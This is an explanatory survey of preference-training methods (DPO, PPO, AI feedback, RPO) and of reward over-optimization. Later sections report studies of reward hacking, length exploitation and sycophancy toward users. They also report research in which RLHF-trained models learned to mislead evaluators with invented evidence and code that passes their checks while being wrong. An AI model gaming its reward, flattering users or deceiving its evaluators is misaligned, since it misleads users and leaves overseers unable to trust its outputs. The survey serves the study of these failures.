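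The largest models in these tests had 6 billion parameters, and the PPO baselines may have been weak. For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues tried a publicly available PPO model but found no prompt or sampling setting that made it beat the base model. DPO's early advantage came partly from needing almost no hyperparameter tuning.

The tradeoff is that developers can no longer score new outputs during training. In PPO, the reward model scores each new answer the policy generates, so bad behavior that appears halfway through training can still receive a low score. DPO trains only on the answers already in its dataset. It also needs a labeled pair for every prompt, whereas PPO can train on prompts alone.

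### Replacing the rater

Anthropic had begun to use AI raters before DPO existed. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes how the company trained an assistant to be harmless "without any human feedback labels for harms". People wrote a short list of principles, called the constitution. In the first stage, a model criticized and revised its own answers to harmful requests using these principles, and Anthropic fine-tuned it on the revisions. In the second stage, a model judged which of two answers better followed a principle, and its choices replaced human harmlessness comparisons in RLHF. The helpfulness data still came from human comparisons.

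One aim was to get rid of the evasive replies that Anthropic's earlier harmlessness data had encouraged. Another was to make it faster to change what the assistant should refuse. Anthropic could edit the principles and have the model relabel the pairs, without waiting for new human annotations.

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google compared AI labels with human ones on summarization, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. Policies trained on either kind performed comparably. AI labels also improved a policy beyond its SFT starting point when the labeling model was no larger than the policy, and even when it was the same checkpoint, so at least some of the gain does not depend on copying a stronger model. This may be because models, like people, can often recognize a better answer more easily than they can write one. The team also found that having an off-the-shelf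 language model score responses directly during reinforcement learning worked better than training a reward model on that model's labels.

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the dataset that brought AI feedback to open developers. The team gathered 63,967 instructions from six public datasets and had four models answer each one. They drew the four at random from a pool of 17 that ranged from small open models to GPT-4. The pool included strong and weak models from the same families, so that a rater or reward model could not simply associate a family's style with quality.

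GPT-4 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Its prompt included a description of each score and an instruction to justify the scores in writing. GPT-4 received all four answers to an instruction together, which made the scores more consistent. This produced about 340,000 possible preference pairs, at least twice as many as in any other public preference dataset the team listed.

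A 13-billion-parameter reward model trained only on these scores correctly predicted 66.7% of human choices in Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. Adding public human data raised this to 71.0%, close to the 72.0% of Meta's much larger Llama 2 reward model. Cui and colleagues also trained a 13-billion-parameter chat model with PPO against the improved reward model. The chat model's average win rate on three sets of prompts, judged by GPT-4, rose from 52.9% to 69.7%.

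To check GPT-4 as a rater, the team had three students compare 400 pairs of answers, with ties allowed. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time, slightly more often than the students agreed with one another, and with the students' majority vote 68.6% of the time. Random choices would have agreed 33% of the time. These figures support using GPT-4 in place of one human rater, but average agreement can hide differences that cancel out. On a subset of the pairs, people and GPT-4 gave the trained model similar overall win rates, 64.3% and 67.3%, but people rated it 11 points higher than GPT-4 did on one set of prompts and 15 points lower on another.

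A single AI rater repeats its biases across the whole dataset, whereas some individual biases average out when many people label the data. Cui and colleagues warn that language models can favor an answer because of its position, length or style.

### Zephyr and Tülu 2

A Hugging Face team that included Lambert combined the two ideas in October 2023 in *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023), without any human annotation. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on about 200,000 dialogues written by GPT-3.5, then applied DPO to UltraFeedback. For each prompt, they used the answer with the highest average score as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. Training typically took two to four hours on 16 Nvidia A100 chips.

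On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades two-turn conversations out of 10, Zephyr scored 7.34. Llama 2-Chat, with ten times as many parameters and more than a million human comparisons behind it, scored 6.86. A test of the separate steps, each with one pass through the data, shows where the gain came from:

| Training applied to Mistral 7B | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|
| DPO without SFT | 4.76 |
| SFT on dialogues | 6.64 |
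| The same, then SFT on UltraFeedback's best answers | 6.19 |
| SFT on dialogues, then DPO on UltraFeedback | 7.00 |

Training the model to imitate the best answers made it slightly worse, while training it on the contrast between those answers and worse ones improved it. Without supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model had not even learned the format of a conversation.

The win over Llama 2-Chat needs a caveat because GPT-4 both rated the training data and graded the test. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 favors models distilled from it, as well as wordy answers that may be wrong. Zephyr remained weak in mathematics and coding, and it had no safety training. On a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, it scored 61.4%, compared with 69.8% for Llama 2-Chat. Still, Zephyr showed that a small team could do preference training in an afternoon.

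Tülu 2, a family of fine-tuned Llama 2 models from Ai2 and the University of Washington, applied DPO to larger models. It covered all Llama 2 sizes, with public weights and data. According to *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the largest model achieved state-of-the-art results on AlpacaEval, another test judged by GPT-4, and on Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between anonymous answers. DPO on UltraFeedback raised the 13-billion-parameter model's average across 11 benchmarks from 56.8 to 61.0. Nearly all of the gain was in truthfulness and instruction-following, and factual knowledge did not improve.

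The same study trained that model with DPO on 14 public preference datasets, and UltraFeedback came first. Training on Anthropic's human comparisons gave an average of 58.1, although there were more than twice as many of them. The datasets also differed in their prompts and in the models that wrote the answers, so this doesn't prove that GPT-4 is a better rater than a person. AlpacaFarm allows a closer comparison because it has both human and GPT-4 labels. The human labels gave an average of 56.2 and the GPT-4 labels 56.9, although the GPT-4 set was twice as large. UltraFeedback's diversity and its separate scores for each quality probably explain more of its success than the choice of rater.

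### Llama 3's six rounds

Large companies adopted DPO too, but kept their reward models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta trained a family of models with up to 405 billion parameters by repeating one loop six times:

1. Raters compare answers from several of the latest models, and Meta trains a reward model on all the comparisons collected so far.
2. The best available model writes 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, and the reward model picks one.
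3. Meta fine-tunes on the selected answers, together with synthetic data for particular skills and a small amount of human-curated data.
4. Meta applies DPO to the result, using mainly the newest comparisons.
5. Meta averages the parameters of models trained with different data or settings, and the best models supply the answers for the next round.

The policy never trains directly on the reward model's score, and the reward model "only filters", according to Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*. Meta also used the reward model to clean the fine-tuning data, treating the top quarter of scores as high quality. A Llama model rated the same data, and its ratings often differed from the reward model's. Meta kept every example that either model rated as high quality, because this combination found the most good examples in an internal test.

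Human raters worked much as they had for Llama 2, but after choosing an answer they could also edit it or tell the model how to improve it. This produced a three-way ranking, with the edited answer first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last. Meta trained only on pairs in which the rater had called the preferred answer "better" or "significantly better", and discarded the closer ones.

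Meta made two changes to DPO to address weaknesses of a loss based on the difference between chosen and rejected answers. Both answers contain the same formatting tokens, such as the marker that ends an answer, and DPO trains the model to make those tokens more likely in one and less likely in the other. Meta saw models repeat themselves at the end of an answer or stop abruptly, so it left these tokens out of the loss. It also added a loss term, with a weight of 0.2, that trains the model to imitate the chosen answer, to keep that answer's probability from falling.

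Meta also tried PPO. It reports that DPO used less compute on large models and performed better, especially at following precise instructions, but it publishes no figures for the comparison. A team member quoted by Interconnects said DPO also had an organizational advantage, because people working on coding or mathematics could each prepare data independently and feed it into the same simple loop.

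Training the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on its own coding answers did not help and could make it worse. Meta therefore checked the code by running it. The model wrote a program and tests for it, received any error messages, and tried again. Meta added only the dialogues that passed every check to the training set. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first and then corrected.

### Nemotron-4 340B and reward-aware preference optimization

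Nvidia went further in replacing people with models. Its *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) states that models generated over 98% of the data used to align its 340-billion-parameter chat model. Human annotators contributed about 20,000 examples. Nvidia used half for SFT and the other half, the HelpSteer2 dataset, for the reward model and preference training.

Those 10,000 HelpSteer2 examples had a large influence because the reward model trained on them judged most of the synthetic preference data. Nvidia trained the model to predict raters' scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity instead of using the Bradley-Terry loss. Nvidia then combined the five scores into a weighted sum and found that this approach distinguished helpfulness from length better than training on pairs.

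Nvidia made preference pairs by having several intermediate models answer each prompt. When a reference answer or a program could determine which answer was correct, Nvidia used it to choose between them. For other prompts, it first had a language model compare two answers twice, swapping their order the second time, and kept only consistent verdicts. It later switched to the reward model, which was right on 87% of the hard chat pairs in RewardBench, compared with 54% for the language model. GPT-4 scored about 75% on those pairs, so the gap reflects the particular language model used as a judge as well as the method.

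Nvidia used progressively better models to generate training data. Mixtral 8x7B, a much smaller open model, generated the first round. The model trained on that data outperformed Mixtral and generated the next round.

Over-optimization also occurred with DPO, which does not use a separate reward model. The probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers both fell during training, even when the chosen answers were good. With long training the policy overfit, and a gain on one benchmark usually came with a loss on another. Adding an imitation loss on the chosen answers helped only partly.

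Nvidia's diagnosis was that DPO ignores how much better the chosen answer is. It keeps widening the margin even when the rejected answer is nearly as good, and so trains the model away from good text. Reward-aware preference optimization (RPO) instead gives each pair a target. Let $a$ be the policy's margin, the expression inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss, and let $b$ be the gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers. The RPO loss is

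$$\sigma(b)\log\frac{\sigma(b)}{\sigma(a)} + \big(1-\sigma(b)\big)\log\frac{1-\sigma(b)}{1-\sigma(a)}.$$

This is the KL divergence between the reward model's and the policy's predictions of which answer wins. It is zero when $a = b$. In the earlier example, the policy's margin was 0.3, which corresponds to a probability of 57%. If the reward model's gap is also 0.3, RPO doesn't change the margin, while DPO would still increase it with a weight of 0.43. If the gap is 2, the target probability is 88%, and RPO increases the margin with a weight of 0.31, the difference between 88% and 57%.

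Nvidia ran one round of DPO and then three of RPO:

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | RPO, round 1 | RPO, round 2 | RPO, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 7.99 | 7.90 | 8.21 | 8.31 | 8.22 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics, %) | 87.9 | 88.5 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 92.3 |
| HumanEval (coding, %) | 66.5 | 67.1 | 70.7 | 68.3 | 73.2 |
| IFEval (precise instructions, %) | 61.4 | 61.7 | 78.2 | 79.9 | 79.9 |

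The new loss may not account for all of the large jump on IFEval. RPO training used 300,000 pairs, compared with 160,000 for DPO, with less strict filtering, and it started from the model that DPO had produced. Nvidia reports no run in which DPO had the same data and number of rounds.

Lambert wrote in Interconnects that most people did not consider Nemotron's post-training as strong as Llama 3's, where Meta had paid for human preferences throughout. He thought it was an open question how much of that human work AI judges and reward models could replace.

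### DPO against PPO

Two studies in 2024 compared DPO and PPO under controlled conditions, and both favored PPO. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) begins with a theoretical weakness in DPO. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never gives the third, and the only comparison in the preference data ranks the first above the second. DPO's loss reaches its minimum whenever the second answer's probability is zero, so a policy that gives the first answer 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time minimizes the loss. PPO rules this out because it applies the KL penalty to the policy's own outputs.

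The study found milder versions of the problem in real training, which stops well before such extremes. On a dataset of safety comparisons, a Llama 2 model trained with DPO gave safe answers 55.4% of the time, against 99.5% with PPO. The dataset's answers were unlike the model's own, and fine-tuning the model on the dataset's safe answers before DPO raised the figure to 71.8%. An iterative version of DPO, in which the policy wrote new answers and a reward model labeled them, reached 99.9%, but its answers were much less helpful than PPO's. The methods were closer on Anthropic's dialogue data, where GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, and called the rest ties.

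The widest gap was on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. The SFT model solved 15.2% of the test problems when it could submit ten programs selected from 1,000 attempts. PPO raised this to 22.4%, while iterative DPO lowered it to 3.2%. Plain DPO solved none, and many of its outputs were meaningless fragments of code. The reward in these runs came from test cases, so the results show the value of training on fresh attempts with a nearly perfect reward but provide little evidence about learning from human preferences. Plain DPO's zero also looks more like the result of a failed training run than the best DPO can do.

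PPO also needed careful setup. On the easiest problems in another coding benchmark, a basic version cut the SFT model's success rate from 38.6% to 18.0%. Xu and colleagues reached 44.4% only after they normalized the advantages, used much larger batches and slowly updated the reference model toward the policy.

Ivison and colleagues provide the better test for ordinary chat data. They trained the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model on five preference datasets, giving DPO and the reward model for PPO exactly the same pairs. PPO had the higher average on all five, by 0.7 points overall:

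| Skill | PPO's average lead over DPO, in points |
|---|---|
| Coding | +2.9 |
| Safety | +2.3 |
| Reasoning | +1.3 |
| Instruction-following | +0.1 |
| Factuality | −0.1 |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 |

PPO's advantage in coding appeared on every dataset, but its advantage in safety came almost entirely from one, a set of Chatbot Arena votes where training with DPO had made the model much less safe. The choice of data mattered more than the choice of algorithm. DPO on UltraFeedback averaged 61.0, higher than PPO on any of the other four datasets.

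PPO can train on unlabeled prompts, which helped in one narrow case. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model and prompts from the GSM8K training set, PPO raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K from 46% to 62%. When Ivison and colleagues added mathematics and coding prompts to a general mixture, overall performance did not improve.

These results are compatible with Meta's preference for DPO. Meta collected comparisons on recent versions of its own models, which reduces the mismatch that hurt DPO in Xu and colleagues' experiments. It also used its reward model to score fresh answers during rejection sampling. This loop recovered much of the benefit of online training that DPO gives up, without generating text during every update.

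Lambert thought in 2024 that DPO scales more easily but that online methods like PPO can ultimately perform better. For a team with a fixed set of chat comparisons, PPO's lead of 0.7 points is small given the extra work of training a reward model and a value function, generating text throughout training, and tuning the whole system. The case for reinforcement learning is stronger in coding and mathematics, where a model's own attempts can be rewarded reliably. DPO began to disappear from leading recipes after DeepSeek-R1 made reinforcement learning with such rewards central in 2025.

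## What happens when a model is trained too hard on a learned reward, 2022 to 2024

Anthropic and Nvidia both encountered over-optimization, in which training continues past the point where a higher score from the reward model means a better answer. Finding that point takes many human ratings, because developers must measure the model repeatedly during training, and each measurement needs enough ratings to detect a small difference.

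### Measuring over-optimization with a stand-in for people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the cost of human labels by treating the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. They used 90,000 of the labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

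They measured the amount of optimization by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the one it started from. For best-of-N sampling the divergence follows directly from the number of samples, as $\ln N - (N-1)/N$. With the starting policy's average gold score set to zero, two simple formulas fit the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

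In both formulas, $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly further optimization erodes it. For best-of-N with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the gold score is 0.9 at $d = 1$ and peaks at 2.5 at $d = 5$, where the slope $\alpha - 2\beta d$ is zero. It falls to 1.6 at $d = 8$ and to 0 at $d = 10$, where the answers are no better than before optimization, even though the proxy score rises throughout.

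These values make the arithmetic easy but are not realistic, since reaching $d = 5$ would take about 200 billion samples per prompt. The largest experiment used 60,000, or a $d$ of about 3.2. Gao and colleagues had chosen the best-of-N formula using data up to 1,000 samples, so the larger experiment tested how well the formula extrapolated.

The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$, the gain peaks at 3.1 when $d$ is 10.3, which is a KL divergence of about 106. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so a given divergence does not mean the same amount of optimization in both. The two methods look much more alike when plotted against the proxy score, though reinforcement learning reached a higher gold score at its peak.

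Larger proxies tolerated more optimization. As proxy size increased, $\beta$ fell smoothly, and in the reinforcement learning fits the team could keep $\alpha$ the same for every size. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons, below which proxies of all sizes did little better than chance. Four passes over the same comparisons were no better than one, while a single pass over four times as many helped substantially.

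A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one because it started from better answers, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues tested only these two policy sizes.

Noise in the proxy explains part of the shortfall. Suppose a proxy score is true quality plus independent random error, both normally distributed with the same variance. Choosing answers with high scores selects partly for positive errors, so quality improves by only half as much as the score. Such noise alone cannot make quality fall. Quality falls only if the relationship between score and quality changes as the policy's answers become less like the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length well beyond the point where it helps. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the $\beta$ term to failures of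 this kind.

### The same pattern in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet its results follow a similar curve. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two variants, each with seven settings of the KL coefficient. One variant, IPO, sets a fixed target for the margin between the chosen and rejected answers. The other, SLiC, stops widening the margin once it is large enough. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset, and the models' win rate replaced the gold score.

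As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell, and Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fit the results well. A quadratic in $d$ fit about equally well, so the results are stronger evidence for the rise and fall than for the exact formula. When the KL constraint was loose, models often did best after training on a quarter of the data and got worse over the rest of a single pass. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline when trained with IPO.

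Meta and Nvidia had added an imitation loss to try to keep the probability of chosen answers from falling. Rafailov and colleagues found that win rates at first improved as this probability fell and only later got worse, so some decline seems to be part of successful training. Developers also could not tell when to stop from DPO's own statistics, because among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward on preference pairs predicted how good the generated summaries were.

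The likely cause is that DPO's loss does not stop the policy from shifting probability to answers that no rater has seen, a weakness Xu and colleagues also identified.

### Errors in the labels and errors in the reward model

The gold model's labels were correct by definition, so Gao and colleagues measured only the errors a reward model adds when it learns from labels. Human labels can be wrong, because a rater may miss a bug or believe a false claim. Gao and colleagues name this as a second source of over-optimization that their experiment leaves out.

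Paying for more comparisons or a larger reward model can bring the learned score closer to raters' judgments. But if the raters are wrong, the improved model will reproduce their mistakes more accurately. Researchers studied three biases in 2023 and 2024 that mix reward-model error and rater error in different proportions.

### Length

Developers had long noticed that RLHF makes answers longer. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the reward gain comes from this added length in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three preference datasets and sorted the answers from before and after training into groups of similar length. They then compared the rewards within each group, where a gain could not come from length.

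They also replaced the reward model with a formula that only rewarded answers for being close to a target length, longer than the starting model's average. AI judges compared the results with the original SFT model:

| | WebGPT (web questions) | Stack (technical questions) | RLCD (dialogue) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the preferences | Human raters | User upvotes | Model-generated pairs |
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
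| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over SFT, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over SFT, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

A reward based only on length did about as well as one learned from up to 100,000 comparisons. The AI judges may favor long answers, but that cannot fully explain the result, because choosing the longest of eight answers from the SFT model won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, even though those answers were longer than the ones from length-only training. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty made the difference by discouraging repetition, so that the policy could lengthen its answers only by adding description. Without the penalty, the length-only reward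 did little better than the SFT model on these two datasets.

The last two rows of the table suggest that the reward models greatly exaggerated a slight preference for longer answers in the labels. On WebGPT, raters chose the longer answer only slightly more often than chance, yet the reward model's scores were strongly related to length. During training, the reward models gave the two answers in most pairs nearly equal scores and learned little from those pairs. Their confident predictions, right or wrong, mostly favored the longer answer. The models may therefore have learned to favor length from a small group of easy examples and then applied that rule everywhere.

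### Agreement with the user

Researchers had found sycophancy in assistants from several companies before it became a public problem for OpenAI in 2025, when the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user questioned a correct answer and asked whether the assistant was sure, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with Llama 2 the most affected. The assistants also gave warmer feedback on an argument or poem when the user claimed to like it or to have written it.

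To see whether human preferences encourage this, the team had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data using 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. A simple statistical model using only these features predicted the raters' choices 71.3% of the time, about as well as Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter reward model. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though no single feature changed the chance that raters preferred an answer by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also preferred truthful answers, so the data favored both truthfulness and agreement with the user.

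During reinforcement learning against the reward model for Claude 2, the language model increasingly gave biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes. Best-of-N sampling with the same reward model made it repeat users' mistakes less often. The language model was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began.

Sharma and colleagues then wrote prompts stating 266 common misconceptions and compared answers that endorsed the misconception with answers that corrected it. To make the false answers persuasive, they used a reward model to pick the best of 4,096 attempts. Claude 2's reward model scored the false answer higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the false answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the false answer won almost half the time. Human raters, who could not look anything up, also became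 less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. These raters did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so their errors show that people can prefer a convincing false answer even when it doesn't match their own beliefs.

More recent work suggests that sycophancy is several behaviors with different causes. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured 13 open checkpoints from five model families. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from models with only pretraining but present in every post-trained model. Some of these had only had SFT, so preference training cannot be the sole cause. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) studied three proposed types of sycophancy that produce very similar text. A text classifier could barely tell them apart, but the model's internal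 activations separated them perfectly from layer 14 onward. If the types are this distinct, it is less surprising that one reward model increased some and reduced others.

*Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the whole literature for not checking whether people perceive the measured behavior as sycophantic. For example, giving in to an objection can be reasonable when the user knows more than the model. The criticism is weaker for tests in which the assistant abandons an answer known to be correct.

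### Answers that persuade without being correct

Raters' mistakes are most damaging when training makes them more frequent. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for this effect by comparing each answer's correctness, a person's judgment of its correctness, and the reward used in training.

Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to answer questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens and argue for its answers. One run used a reward model trained on judgments of such arguments, and another used one trained on general Chatbot Arena votes. The researchers also trained a second 7-billion-parameter model to write programs. They had too little human data to train a reward model for this task, so they observed how people checked programs and imitated that by giving a reward of 1 if a program passed the two easiest available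 tests.

Afterwards, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 computer science and engineering students had ten minutes for each program. They earned more for correct judgments and did not know which model had produced the output:

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval, in points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
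| Evaluators' error rate before and after RLHF | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed, so nearly all the additional approval was for wrong outputs. When defending a wrong answer, the trained question-answering model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less often. The programs became harder to read and lacked the errors that people look for first. Incorrect programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote, an early example of a problem that became a central worry once developers trained on checkable rewards.

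The programming result is the clearest evidence that raters' shortcuts cause harm, because no learned reward model was involved. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often. The study was limited to small models and evaluators working under time pressure. But much of the data behind commercial reward models also comes from people judging quickly, and a developer who checks a few examples by hand could be misled in the same way.

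### Penalties on divergence and length

The KL penalty is the usual safeguard against over-optimization, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments, runs with and without it had the same gold score at a given KL divergence. The penalty only made training settle earlier on the same curve, so stopping a run without the penalty at that point would have worked equally well. The team warned that this result might depend heavily on training settings.

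A strong KL penalty does prevent a decline, but it also limits how much the model improves. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) found that PPO against a single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to keep the gold score from falling, and that a penalty this strong also suppressed much of the improvement. Singhal and colleagues tripled their KL coefficient and got shorter answers on WebGPT, but AI judges preferred the model trained with ordinary PPO on all three datasets.

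Penalizing length directly was even less reliable. On two of the three datasets, training with the penalty did not raise the reward. On RLCD, the average answer shrank from 94 tokens to 72, and the model won only 44% of comparisons with ordinary PPO. Rafailov and colleagues found that a length correction for DPO did not prevent over-optimization either, which suggests that length was not the only weakness being exploited.

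Changing the preference data showed more promise. Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On Stack, the resulting policy wrote shorter answers than the SFT model and beat ordinary PPO 57% of the time. But on WebGPT, the reward model trained on balanced data was right only 52.6% of the time, little better than guessing, and on RLCD the correlation between reward and length hardly changed. Another method added pairs that ranked an answer to the question asked above a good answer to a different question. This weakened the correlation on every dataset without reducing accuracy, but the trained policies beat ordinary PPO only on Stack.

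### Ensembles and averaged reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, a policy is less likely to exploit several of them at once. Coste and colleagues tested this with five proxy reward models, trained on the same data with different random seeds. They combined the scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

Suppose four reward models score an answer at 1 and a fifth mistakenly scores it at 6, while all five score a second answer at 1.5. Under the mean, the first answer wins with a score of 2, solely because of the fifth model's mistake. Under the minimum, the second answer wins, 1.5 to 1. The second answer also wins if half the variance is subtracted from the mean, because the first answer's variance is 4, which lowers its score to 0.

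The experiment copied Gao and colleagues' design with open models, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. The team also ran it with a random 25% of the labels reversed to imitate disagreement among raters. For best-of-N with up to 12,500 samples, the two cautious methods, taking the minimum score and penalizing variance, showed no over-optimization. Ensembles finished about 30% above the average single model with clean labels and up to about 75% above it with noisy ones. Some of this advantage comes from comparing final scores, after the single models had passed their peaks. With PPO, the cautious methods reduced over-optimization but needed a small KL penalty to stop it completely. Its coefficient was 0.01, a twentieth of what a single reward model required.

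*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reached a less optimistic conclusion using real preference data. The Google team pretrained the same language model five times with different random seeds, then trained five reward models from each. All 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. Once a policy had been optimized against one of them, the others disagreed about its answers, especially those from a different pretraining run. Given 16 answers, two reward models from different pretraining runs chose different best answers more than half the time. Similar accuracy on a test set therefore does not guarantee similar results in training, which is a problem for reward model benchmarks.

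Ensembles whose members differed in pretraining beat those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both beat single models. Neither kind of ensemble removed errors that all its members shared. Policies trained for helpfulness still overused formulaic answer formats, those trained for summary quality wrote too much, and those trained for factual accuracy wrote too little. Coste and colleagues' artificial noise was random, so it did not give their models a shared bias to learn. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that adding members to an ensemble cancels independent errors, but that if the members share a bias, the policy converges on what the biased average scores highest.

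Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero, so taking the minimum score across reward models is meaningless unless the models share the same zero point. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero.

Researchers have reduced the compute needed to use several reward models together. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave a single network three output layers, each with its own score. In a test with a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, this performed about as well as three separate networks. Ramé and colleagues (2024) averaged the parameters of several reward models into one network, which takes no more compute to run than an ordinary reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that this work covered only models with the same pretraining. The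 averaged model should therefore keep many of the errors that come from that pretraining.

### Fresh comparisons

Gao and colleagues also used their formula to estimate the benefit of collecting new comparisons as the policy changes, as Anthropic and Meta did. If training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score increases by

$$\beta\, d \ln k.$$

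In the earlier example, where one round of reinforcement learning gained 3.1, five rounds over the same distance would gain 8.1. This calculation is generous because it assumes that distances add up across rounds and that each new reward model scores the current policy's outputs as accurately as the first scored the original policy's. The lower accuracy of Anthropic's reward model on later batches makes the second assumption doubtful. Anthropic's equal-data experiment is still the best direct evidence that fresh comparisons help.

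New comparisons cannot correct mistakes that raters keep making. In Wen and colleagues' study, evaluators accepted most of the trained question-answering models' wrong answers, so more labels from them would probably have reinforced the problem. Better labels require more time, more expertise, or an independent way to check the answer. Sharma and colleagues found that a better judge could reduce sycophancy on the hardest misconceptions. When Claude 2's reward model selected from 4,096 answers written by a model instructed to be sycophantic, about 75% of the final answers were still sycophantic. An ideal judge that always preferred the truth would have left about 25%.

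### Newer reward models

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the gold-model experiment with much stronger models. A 70-billion-parameter Nvidia reward model supplied the labels, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The largest training set had 300,000 comparisons, 300 for each of 1,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. The evaluation used 8,192 answers to each of 128 other prompts and measured the highest average gold score that best-of-N could reach with each proxy.

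Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of data. Here, the peak gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, $M$. In theory, the achievable gain $\Delta$ follows

$$\Delta \sim \sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\, K\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence the policy may use. The reasoning resembles best-of-N sampling, in which the expected maximum of many normally distributed scores grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. A dataset of $M$ comparisons can provide information about at most $2M$ answers, so it supports only that much selection. The formula also implies that a developer with more data can safely let the policy move further from its starting point.

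Returns to data diminish quickly under this rule. Going from 100,000 comparisons to a million would take 100 times as many new labels as going from 1,000 to 10,000, but would add about 80% as much quality. The exact formula is less certain than the general shape. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fit almost as well, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. Both fit far better than linear or square-root growth in the number of comparisons.

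The results extend the earlier findings about data to modern reward models, but they are weaker evidence about over-optimization. The new formula levels off once the policy exceeds what the data can support, whereas Gao and colleagues' curves turn downward. Aouad and colleagues used no human labels. Instead of training a policy, they approximated reinforcement learning by reweighting answers the original model had already written, so the experiment could not produce new kinds of answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

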